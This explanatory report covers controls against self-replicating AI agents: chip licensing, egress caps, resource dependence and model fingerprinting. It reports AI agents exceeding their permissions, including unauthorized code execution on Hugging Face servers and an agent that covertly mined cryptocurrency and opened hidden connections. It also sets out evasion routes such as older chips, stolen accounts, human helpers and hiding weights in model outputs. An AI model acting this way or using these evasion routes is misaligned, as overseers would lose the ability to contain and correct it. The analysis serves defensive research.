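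A chip's license permits an intruder's work as well as the owner's. A replicator that breaks into a company's licensed server needs no license of its own, because the company keeps renewing the server's. If nobody discovers the intrusion, the copies keep running, though the company might notice its allowance running out early, since the blocks count operations rather than hours. Once someone discovers the intrusion, the authority can refuse the next license. This stops every copy on the server, including any the company failed to find, but it also stops the company's own work.

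Metered inference applies the same kind of countdown to a model's output. A license might permit a million tokens, after which the model needs a new license. If a chip or an outside server keeps the count, a thousand copies sharing one license can produce no more text than a single copy, though they may produce it sooner. Setting up a new host takes many tokens, so a tight limit could also prevent an agent from doing it. But if the count is stored in the copy's own files, each new copy gets its own allowance.

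Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design that Nora Ammann, David Dalrymple and others described in 2025, would allow more detailed rules. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor the chip's work and permit only what met the agreed rules, which could change over time. Similarly, Petrie suggests that later versions of his blocks could accept licenses for particular weights. Such a chip could block an unapproved open-weight model, which encryption and a key server can't do, but someone would again have to decide which models to approve.

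### What companies and lawmakers had done by late 2026

The embedded off-switch is a design with size estimates but no test chip. Petrie expects AI chips with such blocks would take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older chips. He earlier proposed a version that uses the security hardware already in chips. That version would be the fastest to introduce, but a physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it.

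Companies have gone further with systems that report where a chip is. In one method, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometers. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100.

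*Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, as an open-source monitoring program that runs on a customer's servers and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the components are genuine. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program at neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States.

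TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia hadn't disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. The program only collects readings, so it doesn't require chips to have permission to run.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some check on exported AI chips to stop smuggling to countries such as China. Its requirements have become milder. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 didn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에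 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, then offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the department a year to require a mechanism that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism can be a location check, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) estimated that the House bill would require ten more officials and cost the agency $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

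This text would do little to control replication. It bars reading the law as a mandate for a kill switch or for a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a set area. It doesn't cover chips in the United States or chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so a replicator on an American server or a household device would be outside the law. On the chips it does cover, the required mechanism could reveal that a chip had moved, but not what it was running.

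The Act was close to passing by early December. The Senate's defense bill already included it in November, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to its inclusion in the final bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill.

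An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. That argument became harder to make once Nvidia required customers to install its own tracking program. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against kill switches and backdoors in an August 2025 post, saying they would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

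Petrie's design addresses part of this objection. His blocks have no off command for a remote attacker to forge, because they accept only licenses, which extend their permission to work. To shut chips down, the attacker would have to cut them off from the licensing authority or destroy its keys. An error in the blocks could still stop chips that have a valid license.

### Where a license fails

Licensing depends on four assumptions, which differ widely in how much it takes to make them fail.

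| Weak point | Assumption that fails | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold without the feature | Every capable machine needs a license | Use of an older machine | $1–2 an hour to rent an A100 |
| Theft of the signing key | Only the authority can sign licenses | The authority's key storage, or the staff who control it | Probably high, but one theft affects every chip that trusts the key |
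| Impersonation | The issuer can tell a copy from its parent and an agent from a person | The parent's own keys, or one willing person | Very low |
| A check written in software | The copy runs the check it carries | Permission to edit its own files | Almost none |

Older chips leave the largest gap, and selection would favor copies that run on them even if no copy planned to escape. A line of copies on licensed chips stops whenever an owner or the authority withholds a license, while any that happen to settle on older machines continue, so most surviving copies would eventually run on old hardware.

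Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to resist a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A replicator that needs only a few GPUs would have no reason to attack licensed chips, because a helper could buy or rent older, unlicensed ones for much less than the attack would cost.

Whoever steals the signing key can issue unlimited licenses. Petrie recommends keeping it in special hardware, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys is particularly important because manufacturers would wire the public keys into the circuits, so the authority couldn't replace a compromised key on chips already in use. A deliberate evader would have to break into the authority over the network, which is probably much harder than breaking into an ordinary company's server. An assisted evader might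 have a helper who works at the authority.

Human verification gives the best protection against a deliberate evader that has no human helper. A single person who agrees to register new agents can get around it, and the agents' keys would not reveal that the person was acting for a replicator. Cloud providers' identity checks have the same weakness.

A license check in the harness mainly controls faulty copies, and only if it is designed to handle an unreachable license server correctly. Commercial software often keeps working for a while when it can't reach its server, so that customers don't lose access during an outage. If an agent's harness does the same without a time limit, a copy that has lost the server's address can run forever. A harness that refuses to start without a valid response from the server avoids this risk.

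### Power, privacy and outages

An authority that licenses chips could shut down a company, or all the data centers in a country, by withholding renewals. Petrie doesn't settle who should make these decisions, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement. His main safeguard is to divide the power to sign among independent parties. If there were five parties and a license needed three signatures, a single government couldn't license a banned machine or switch off a rival's chips. But any three parties could switch off everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures would make it harder to issue a license improperly, but would also let fewer parties block one.

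The same problem arises in SAGA on a smaller scale. Its rules let users deactivate only their own agents, but users still depend on the Provider to follow those rules. Syros and colleagues assume it will.

Licensing also reveals information about the people who need licenses. SAGA's Provider can see who is trying to contact whom, though it doesn't handle the messages between agents. A request from one of Petrie's chips would contain about 10 kilobytes of one-time numbers and nothing about the work in progress, although more frequent requests would suggest that the chip is doing more work. Sending out even this much data may worry operators who have isolated their data centers from the internet. Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to Nvidia, so customers have to trust the company with them. A FlexHEG processor could check the work on site and report only whether it met the rules.

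The licensing service could also fail and stop machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. This happened on a small scale in March 2018, when Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working because the company had let a security certificate expire. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. The authority would need to keep copies of its signing keys in several places, because losing all of them would permanently disable every chip.

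Longer leases protect customers from outages but give unauthorized copies more time to run. With a three-day lease, a hijacked server could keep working for up to three days after the authority refused to renew the lease. The authority could give longer leases to hospitals and well-guarded data centers, and shorter ones to companies that rent GPUs to customers they hardly know.

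## Dependence on resources the agent cannot copy

Even a copy that needs no license needs a processor, memory, a network connection and a way to pay for them. Copying an agent's files uses few resources and leaves the original intact, but it doesn't produce another processor, bank balance or person whose identity a provider can verify. Anyone who controls the supply of one of these resources can limit how many copies run, even if the copies have removed every control from their own files.

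How strong that limit is depends on the alternatives. An agent might manage with less of a resource, steal it or earn it.

| Resource | How a copy might get by without the normal supply | Who can refuse the normal supply |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and memory | A smaller model, or other people's machines | Cloud providers |
| Bandwidth | A smaller model, or weights from a public repository | Data centers and network operators |
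| Money | Free services, theft or paid work | Banks, exchanges and customers |
| Verified identity | A stolen identity or a human helper | Any company that checks its customers |

### Processors and memory

Too little memory limits an agent more than a slow processor does. A model still runs on a slow processor, but a machine that can't hold the weights in memory has to split the model with other machines, as Anthropic's TV boxes did, or keep fetching parts of it from disk. The agent can instead switch to a smaller model and lose some ability, though this loss matters less as small open models improve.

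An agent short of computing power can also steal it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a prototype worm they built in 2026 around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They released it in an isolated virtual network of servers, workstations and smart devices with security weaknesses common in companies. The worm ran the model on captured machines that had a GPU. On the others, it ran only a lightweight agent that sent queries to a captured GPU machine. The worm reached half the network in about five days.

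Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional machine at zero, because the owners of the captured machines supply the hardware and electricity. They tested the worm in a worst case, a flat network where machines can reach one another freely, and expect that even basic segmentation would limit it substantially. They withheld the model's name and much of the design to avoid helping criminals, which makes the result hard for others to check.

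The number of GPUs the worm had captured limited how many attacks it could run at once, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. An owner who removes the worm from a GPU machine also cuts off the captured cameras and laptops that rely on it, at least until those devices find another. Defenders therefore gain more by finding one of the few machines that run the model than by finding a device that doesn't.

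The supply of vulnerable machines limits growth even when each one is free. Palisade published a simulator that chains together the success rates and copying times from its experiments. With Claude Opus as the agent, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. At that rate, the population doubles about every 53 minutes. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit. If only 1,000 suitable machines were open to attack, the population could not pass 1,000, which it would reach in about nine hours at the same rate. Growth would slow earlier, because more and more attempts would hit machines that already had a copy.

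A high failure rate slows an agent that steals machines less than one that buys them, because the thief loses little when an attempt fails. In a test of self-sustaining AI viruses described by Import AI (2026), the agent found a vulnerability about 80% of the time, exploited it 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, using ready-made tools for the copying. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall success rate of about 37%, or one new machine for every 2.7 attempts.

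In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code without permission on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained root access to one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet in 6 to 12 months. That would require finding and holding machines on a huge scale, and the July incident is thin evidence that agents could do so. It does show that agents can reach servers that nobody had set up as targets.

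### Bandwidth and caps on outgoing data

Sending *S* gigabytes over a connection of *r* gigabits per second takes

8*S*/*r*

seconds, because a byte is eight bits. For the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, that comes to about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and 26 hours at 10 megabits. The table compares other sizes, assuming one byte per parameter for the small model. The last column shows how long each would take to leave a data center that allowed only 10 gigabytes of unexplained traffic a day.

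| What the agent sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | Under a cap of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and notes | A few kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | No delay |
| Model with 9 billion parameters | 9 GB | 72 seconds | 2 hours | No delay |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 12 days |
| Model of one terabyte | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 100 days |

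Egress controls limit outgoing data. Anthropic announced a preliminary version in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4. The company reasoned that because a large model's weights are so big, slow enough outgoing traffic gives security staff time to notice a theft and block it, even when the thief already controls much of the system. Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits over time.

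A cap on outgoing data must leave room for the answers customers pay for, but text takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, a service that produces a billion tokens a day sends out about 4 gigabytes. Its operator could set a cap well below the size of a large model without delaying any customer. Images, backups and research data take up much more space, so a company that also sends those must use a separate route for them and monitor it.

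Even with a tight cap, someone who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers by subtly changing the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a defense in which a trusted second server repeats some of the calculations with the same random numbers and checks whether it gets the same words. The check has to allow a few words to differ, because different processors round numbers slightly differently, and a thief can hide data only within that allowance. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

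If a thief could use all 4 gigabytes of text a service produces each day to carry stolen weights, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 250 days. With the check in place, it would take more than 50,000 days, or about 137 years. The second estimate assumes that the study's result, which came from models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, holds for a much larger one.

These controls protect large closed models well but do little about anything else. In the example, a 9-gigabyte model fits within one day's allowance, and an agent's prompt and notes fit into one message. The cap has no effect on weights that the new host downloads from a public repository, or on a copy that stays inside the data center.

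### Money

An agent that rents its processors has to keep paying. Suppose a copy earns *y* dollars a day, costs *c* dollars a day to run and lasts *T* days before someone shuts it down, and that starting a successor costs *F* dollars. Over its lifetime the copy can pay for

(*y* − *c*)*T*/*F*

successors. If the result is below one, the population shrinks.

Renting an A100 at $1.50 an hour costs $36 a day, so a copy that earns $60 a day saves $24. If a successor costs $360 to start, including rent until it begins to earn, the copy needs 15 days to pay for one. If the provider closes such accounts after ten days on average, each copy funds an average of two-thirds of a successor, and the line dies out. The provider can do this without finding every copy, as long as it closes accounts faster than the copies can save. On a stolen machine, though, the copy pays no rent and a successor costs almost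 nothing to start, so money no longer limits growth.

Whether agents can earn $60 a day is uncertain. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, which is about agents made only of text files, lists experiments in which agents tried to support themselves through prediction markets, gig work, new cryptocurrency tokens and ordinary job applications. Many failed and some succeeded. The essay also notes that an agent may not need to earn anything at first, because some companies host small programs for free, and a user may have given the agent a credit card number or left a payment account open in the browser. Income per copy would probably fall as the number of copies grew, because copies with the same skills would compete for the same jobs.

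PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) relays a report by an Alibaba-affiliated team whose agent, without being prompted to, began mining cryptocurrency during training and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team found out from a burst of security alerts. Mining on a rented GPU usually earns less than the rent, so it makes sense only on hardware that someone else pays for, as in this case. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent spent the proceeds on more computing power.

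Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold money without a bank. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that anyone can create an account and transfer funds without registration or identification, and that payments are irreversible. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say researchers must still determine which of these threats are realistic. An agent must still find a seller who accepts cryptocurrency, which Allen and colleagues say is little used for payments. Changing it into ordinary money usually requires an exchange. Since 2013 the US Treasury has classed exchanges as money transmitters, which must identify their customers.

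### Identity checks

In April 2025, Black and colleagues reported RepliBench results for five leading models. The models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass the providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9.

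If the attempts are independent, an agent that fails 93% of the time still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is good enough for starting a server, where a failure costs a few cents, but a company that verifies identities can block an applicant after the first bad document. The same score on ten attempts therefore means much less for an identity check than for a technical task.

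These results are also old by the standards of the field. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* cautions that they describe the models tested at the time and may not hold for later ones. It adds that people who give an agent a budget and permissions can remove some of the obstacles agents faced in the laboratory.

Governments require little identity checking of cloud customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had to collect details such as the customer's name, address, source of payment and phone number. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later, and it would not have applied to American customers. Many providers ask for a payment card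 or phone number anyway, mostly to prevent fraud, and this requirement stops an agent that has neither.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, METR examined whether the need for money and identity would stop a large population of rogue agents, and found no decisive barrier. METR estimated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of one kind of email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments. At $36 a day per A100, each $100 million would rent about 7,600 of these GPUs for a year. METR thought that basic customer checks probably wouldn't keep agents from acquiring GPUs, and that gaming GPUs sold at retail made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running models. It also thought that competent agents could hide most of their computing clusters from the authorities.

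In 2024 this argument concerned agents that didn't yet exist. Later experiments support parts of it, but they also suggest that the GPU market matters less than METR thought. An agent that takes over machines doesn't need to earn millions or pass a provider's checks, and a small enough model doesn't need a data-center GPU. However, nobody has shown an agent supporting a growing population of copies from its own income, whether by fraud or honest work. METR estimated how much money there is to take, not how much an agent could take before banks and police responded.

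By 2026, attention had shifted toward the AI companies' own computers. Discussing a METR report from May of that year, the podcast host Robert Wiblin says a model might set up unauthorized copies inside the company that made it because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power often helps. A tight limit on processors could therefore give an agent a reason to look for more.

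Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorized copying may be more likely in a place that already has everything needed to run powerful models, according to the Albanian site Albeu. A copy there has suitable processors and inference software, and it doesn't have to open an account or send the weights past an egress cap. So the developer has to rely on quotas and on control of the keys to the weights.

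### Dependence by design

A developer can also create a dependence deliberately by keeping something the agent needs on the developer's servers. Every closed commercial model already works this way. Albeu notes that engineers had so far contained the incidents that followed the Hugging Face breach by switching the models off. This worked because the agents had no model of their own to fall back on.

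A developer could also hand over most of a model and keep the rest. Each of a model's layers takes a list of numbers from the one before. Suppose the customer's machine runs most of the layers and the developer's server runs a few in the middle:

1. The customer's machine calculates the first layers and sends the result to the server.
2. The server checks that the account is in good standing, runs its own layers and returns the new numbers.
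3. The customer's machine runs the remaining layers and produces one token.
4. The process starts again for the next token.

If the list contains 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, each token requires about 16 kilobytes in each direction, which a home connection can carry. Delay is the greater problem because each token depends on the one before. A 50-millisecond round trip limits the model to 20 tokens per second, even before adding the time for calculation. Customers also have to trust the developer with the intermediate results, which it might be able to use to reconstruct their text, and their model stops working whenever the server is down.

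The arrangement works only if the missing part is hard to rebuild, and some parts are not. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some open models, and after a little retraining the models did almost as well on question-answering tests. A developer would have to show that the model can't do without the layers it withholds, and test this by having someone try to train replacements. Withholding a supporting service, such as a database of the agent's notes, is simpler but usually weaker, because the agent can start keeping notes in a file.

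Biologists have built the same kind of dependence into bacteria and measured how often it fails. In *Biocontainment of Genetically Modified Organisms by Synthetic Protein Design*, Mandell and colleagues (2015) redesigned several enzymes that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to live. The new versions worked only if they contained an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature, so the bacteria died when the researchers stopped supplying it. They found no survivors in their best strains, which, given the number of cells they tested, put the escape rate below about 2.2 in a trillion.

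If an AI control failed that rarely, the chance of an escape in a million copies would be about one in 450,000, compared with 63% at an error rate of one in a million. The bacteria's escape rate is low partly because they have several dependencies. A cell that needs the amino acid for three enzymes has to get around all three dependencies at once, and if each failure is rare and independent, the probabilities multiply.

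The comparison with AI is limited because the bacteria could escape only by accident. They couldn't find out what they were missing, obtain it elsewhere or move their genes into a species that didn't need it. An agent can do something close to changing species by moving its prompt and notes to another model. This one step would get around any number of dependencies built into the original weights, so adding more dependencies wouldn't multiply the protection.

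### Living on someone else's account

A replicator that rents a large model avoids the cost of hosting it, and one that uses a stolen account also avoids the bill. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* describes a criminal market in which sellers pool stolen cloud credentials and resell access to language models. The article is based on research that Google and its security company Mandiant published in November 2026. One service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. An actor linked to that service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, and the victim received a bill of nearly $1 million.

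The buyers and thieves in these cases were people, as far as anyone has reported. An agent with the same access would not have to pay rent or pass an identity check, but closing the account would still stop every copy that used it. The agent can't store the model's answers in advance, because it doesn't know what it will need to ask.

Closing accounts is easier than cleaning infected machines, which defenders have to find first, but its effectiveness depends on how quickly providers act. If thieves supply 20 fresh accounts a day and each works for 12 hours, about ten work at once. If providers close each account within an hour, the average number working falls below one. A market in pooled accounts makes closures less effective because a copy that loses one account can move to the next.

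Spending caps can limit the use of a stolen account before anyone notices the theft. The calls in Google's example cost about $2 each, so a cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped the account after about 500 calls. The worm built by Guan and colleagues needed hundreds of calls for each target. At the same price per call, an agent on the capped account could have attacked only one or two machines a day, though calls to a smaller model would be cheaper. ITWeb reports that Google recommends such caps along with budget alerts. Customers with unpredictable traffic may refuse them because a cap can also interrupt legitimate service when demand is highest.

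A provider also has to want to stop the copies. Several companies sell access to the same open models, so an agent that loses its account with a strict provider may find a less careful one. It can't do this with a closed model that only one company offers, so the cutoff is most reliable for closed models, which are also the ones that would make a replicator most capable. An agent could install a small open model beforehand to use after the cutoff, but its abilities would then drop to that model's level.

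### Scarcity and the four kinds of copy

The damage from faulty copies depends largely on whether the credentials are copied along with the files. A copy without the account key can't pay for anything and soon stops. If the key is in the copied folder, every copy can spend from the same account, and a loop that starts new copies by mistake can use up a month's budget in an afternoon. A cap on the account limits the damage because all the copies draw on one balance, which the provider maintains.

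Scarce resources affect which variants become common. Suppose two models, one of 9 gigabytes and the other of 119, spread over connections of 10 megabits per second. If transfer were the only delay, the smaller model could double 13 times, to about 8,000 copies, in the time the larger one took to double once. Installation also takes time, which would reduce the smaller model's advantage but not eliminate it. Selection would also favor copies that run on free services, unguarded machines or unmonitored accounts. Limits on bandwidth and memory therefore tend to leave a population of small models. That helps defenders for as long as small models are bad at replicating, which Zhou and Freeman expect to be a short period.

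An agent that deliberately evades controls can plan for a shortage of resources. It might save money while its account still works, or choose a model that will run on the machines it expects to find. Planning doesn't give it a face or a legal name, so identity checks are among the few obstacles here that depend on something other than skill. But these checks protect only the resources sold by companies that perform them. An agent that breaks into computers avoids them entirely, and agents' skill at this has been improving quickly. A developer can't patch other people's computers, so its best defense against such an agent is to keep its best weights off every machine it doesn't control.

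An agent with human help can overcome most of these limits cheaply. One person with a credit card can pass the identity check and rent the GPU, or buy a gaming computer and run a small open model at home, where no provider can close the account. People may have their own reasons to help, and someone who wants the proceeds of an attack will pay for the agent's computing power as a business expense. Experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI running wild on its own. Supporting many copies is harder, because a thousand rented GPUs cost around $36,000 a day and need either a customer whom providers will trust with a large bill or many separate accounts. The payments also leave records that lead to a person whom the police can question and charge.

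## Detecting copies that were never authorized

A replicator that finds the machines and money it needs still has to read files, send them somewhere and start a program. Each step can trigger an alert.

### Where a copy shows itself

| Sign | What an observer can record | Who can observe it | Legitimate activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | A program reads every weight file from start to end | The machine's owner | Loading the model, backups, hash checks |
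| Moving the weights | Many gigabytes go to a new address | Whoever runs the network at either end | Setting up a new server, publishing a model, backups |
| Starting a model server | Inference software starts and the GPU's memory fills | The host's owner and, in part, its cloud provider | Any new AI service |
| Sharing one model among machines | The same machines exchange small messages for every token | Network owners and internet providers | Large models split across servers, games, calls |
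| Using a planted credential | Someone tries a login that nobody needs | Whoever planted it | Security scans, curious employees |
| Answering with a fingerprint | The copy gives telltale answers or favors certain words | Anyone who can question the copy or read its text | An authorized copy of the same model |

A model server reads its weights when it starts and may then run for weeks without reading them again, so a second full reading without a restart is suspicious. But an agent with root access could tamper with a log of these readings on the same machine, so the owner has to send the log elsewhere as the machine writes it.

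Network equipment outside the machine records transfers. Most transfers are encrypted, so the operator sees their size, time and addresses but not their contents. A cap on outgoing data gives the operator more time to notice a transfer.

Air and colleagues list unusual GPU use and new vLLM processes on the receiving machine among the signs of a copy. (vLLM is the inference program their agents installed.) A cloud provider can see that a rented GPU is busy, but heavy use is normal for rented GPUs and doesn't by itself indicate a copy.

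Machines that share one model have to exchange data for every token. At the 16 kilobytes per token used earlier for a split model, one of Anthropic's TV boxes producing 0.39 tokens a second would send about 6 kilobytes a second, roughly as much as an internet phone call. That amount is ordinary, but TV boxes in different homes rarely have a reason to contact one another. An internet provider could notice those connections, though it would also find hobbyists who pool their computers to run large open models.

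Planted credentials are login details that look real, sit where an intruder would search and open nothing of value. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so an alert that someone has is rarely a false alarm. Clifford Stoll used a similar idea in the 1980s, when he managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley. He planted files about an invented military project, which kept an intruder connected long enough for investigators to trace him to West Germany.

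Against Palisade's first target, every agent that made a working copy had already found and used login details. Planted login details might have caught some of these agents, but the targets had no such defenses, so the results don't show how often an agent would use them. A replicator that rents its machines would never come across planted login details.

Replicators that rent a model, or that consist only of text, don't move weights or start a model server. The company that runs the model is best placed to detect them, because it can see the same instructions and notes arriving from many accounts. A popular app also sends the same instructions for each of its users, so the company would have to examine the content of the instructions to tell the two apart.

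### How a fingerprint identifies a model

A developer can put a fingerprint into a model or rely on one that training left by accident. Some researchers use "fingerprint" only for the accidental kind and call the deliberate kind a watermark.

A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give particular answers to a secret list of questions, then putting those questions to a suspected copy. The answers must be ones that other models seldom give, but training a model to give absurd answers makes it worse at other tasks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose answers that are uncommon but sensible. For each question, the original model ranks the possible next tokens by probability. The developer skips the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random.

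Since the pick is random and secret, an unrelated model has at most a one in three chance of matching it. If the developer asks *M* questions, picks each answer from *k* tokens and claims the model when more than *m* answers match, the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is at most

exp(−2(*m* − *M*/*k*)²/*M*).

With 300 questions, three tokens to pick from and a threshold of 150 matches, that is about one in 17 million.

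Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such pairs into Llama 3.1 8B without significantly lowering its scores on standard benchmarks. In a version with 8,192 pairs, over 60% survived further training on a common set of instructions. At 60%, a test of 300 questions would produce about 180 matches, well above the threshold. Asking a question may reveal it to whoever runs the suspected copy, so Nasery and colleagues assume that each question works only once. The 8,192 pairs would be enough for 27 such tests.

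Ordinary text can carry a statistical mark. For each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the software is slightly more likely to pick from one of them. In unmarked text, about 500 of every 1,000 words come from the favored half. If 600 do, the odds against coincidence are several billion to one. However, the mark usually comes from the software that picks the words, not from the weights, so a copy that runs the same weights with common inference software would lose the mark even if nobody tried to remove it.

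Accidental fingerprints need no preparation, so they also work for models already released. Two models trained separately end up with very different weights, whereas further training usually changes existing weights only a little. Patterns in a model's writing can also serve as fingerprints, but they are less distinctive.

### What survives changes to the model

In *SoK*, a review of the field, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 149 models built from seven base models. They paired each of 13 source models with all 149, giving 1,937 pairs, and tested whether each method could tell a source's descendants from unrelated models. The table shows the methods' scores after four kinds of change. A score is the probability that a method rates a random descendant as more similar to the source than a random unrelated model, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

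| What the method compares | Further training | Compression | Merging with another model | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (two methods) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Internal activity in use or training (two methods) | 0.73–0.84 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.84–0.89 |
| Answers alone (four methods) | 0.51–0.62 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.57 |

Comparing weights works very well and takes less than a minute on two gaming GPUs. But the observer needs the suspected copy's files, which usually requires already controlling the machine. Methods that work from outside the machine, where detection would help most, did little better than guessing after several of these changes.

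A stricter measure is the share of descendants a method catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of unrelated models. In the review, the methods that compare weights caught 94% and 99%, and those that use answers alone caught between 23% and 36%. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has since caught 40% using answers alone. It asked each model four questions, repeated them with some neighboring letters swapped, and compared how the answers changed. Models with a common origin tend to respond to the same typing errors in similar ways. The test needed 200 answers from each model, which are easy to get from a public service but much harder to get from a hidden copy.

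Secret questions can do better than this, but whether they survive depends on their design. According to *KinGuard* (2026), further training entirely erased one older set and merging quickly erased two older sets, while KinGuard's own fingerprint stayed near 100% after merging. The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived compression and, in most models, further training. Even comparisons of weights can weaken. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two of them scored clearly lower on some heavily retrained models, while a new method scored close to 1. In all three papers, the inventors of a new method tested it themselves, so the high scores need independent confirmation.

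*AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.987 after distillation, but these scores don't show that a developer could recognize a model that someone trained from scratch on the answers of the developer's model. Its Qwen examples compare a student model with the Qwen model it was built from, not with the teacher whose answers it learned. Likewise, Shao and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits much of its source's weights, which excludes a model trained from scratch.

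In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) describe a way to choose a teacher model's words so that any student model trained on its text should carry a detectable trace. They report stronger detection than earlier methods, with little loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and code, even when they didn't know the student's design.

A match shows which model is running but not whether anyone authorized it. For a closed model, a match outside the servers of the developer and its partners is strong evidence of a leak. For an open-weight model, a match is almost no evidence of misuse, because anyone may run one. Nasery and colleagues suggest giving each partner a version with its own set of questions. This would show whose copy leaked but, like a signature, would not show how many more copies were made from it.

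Someone also has to find the suspected copy first, a step that Shao and colleagues do not cover in their review. A self-replicating AI does not have to answer strangers. If it earns money by writing for customers, they will see its text, but they would have to suspect something and know whom to ask. Shao and colleagues also describe early work on recognizing models from the timing of tokens in encrypted traffic. If this method proves reliable, a network operator could check for a model without questioning it.

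### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 large transfers is unauthorized, and that a detector catches 99% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. Among ten million transfers:

- 100 are unauthorized, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are legitimate, and the detector raises an alarm on about 10,000 of them.

Suppose a detector screens 10 million authorized transfers and 100 unauthorized ones. If it catches 99 of the unauthorized transfers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the authorized ones, only 99 of its roughly 10,099 alarms are correct, or about 1%. Catching the last unauthorized transfer would barely change that share. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

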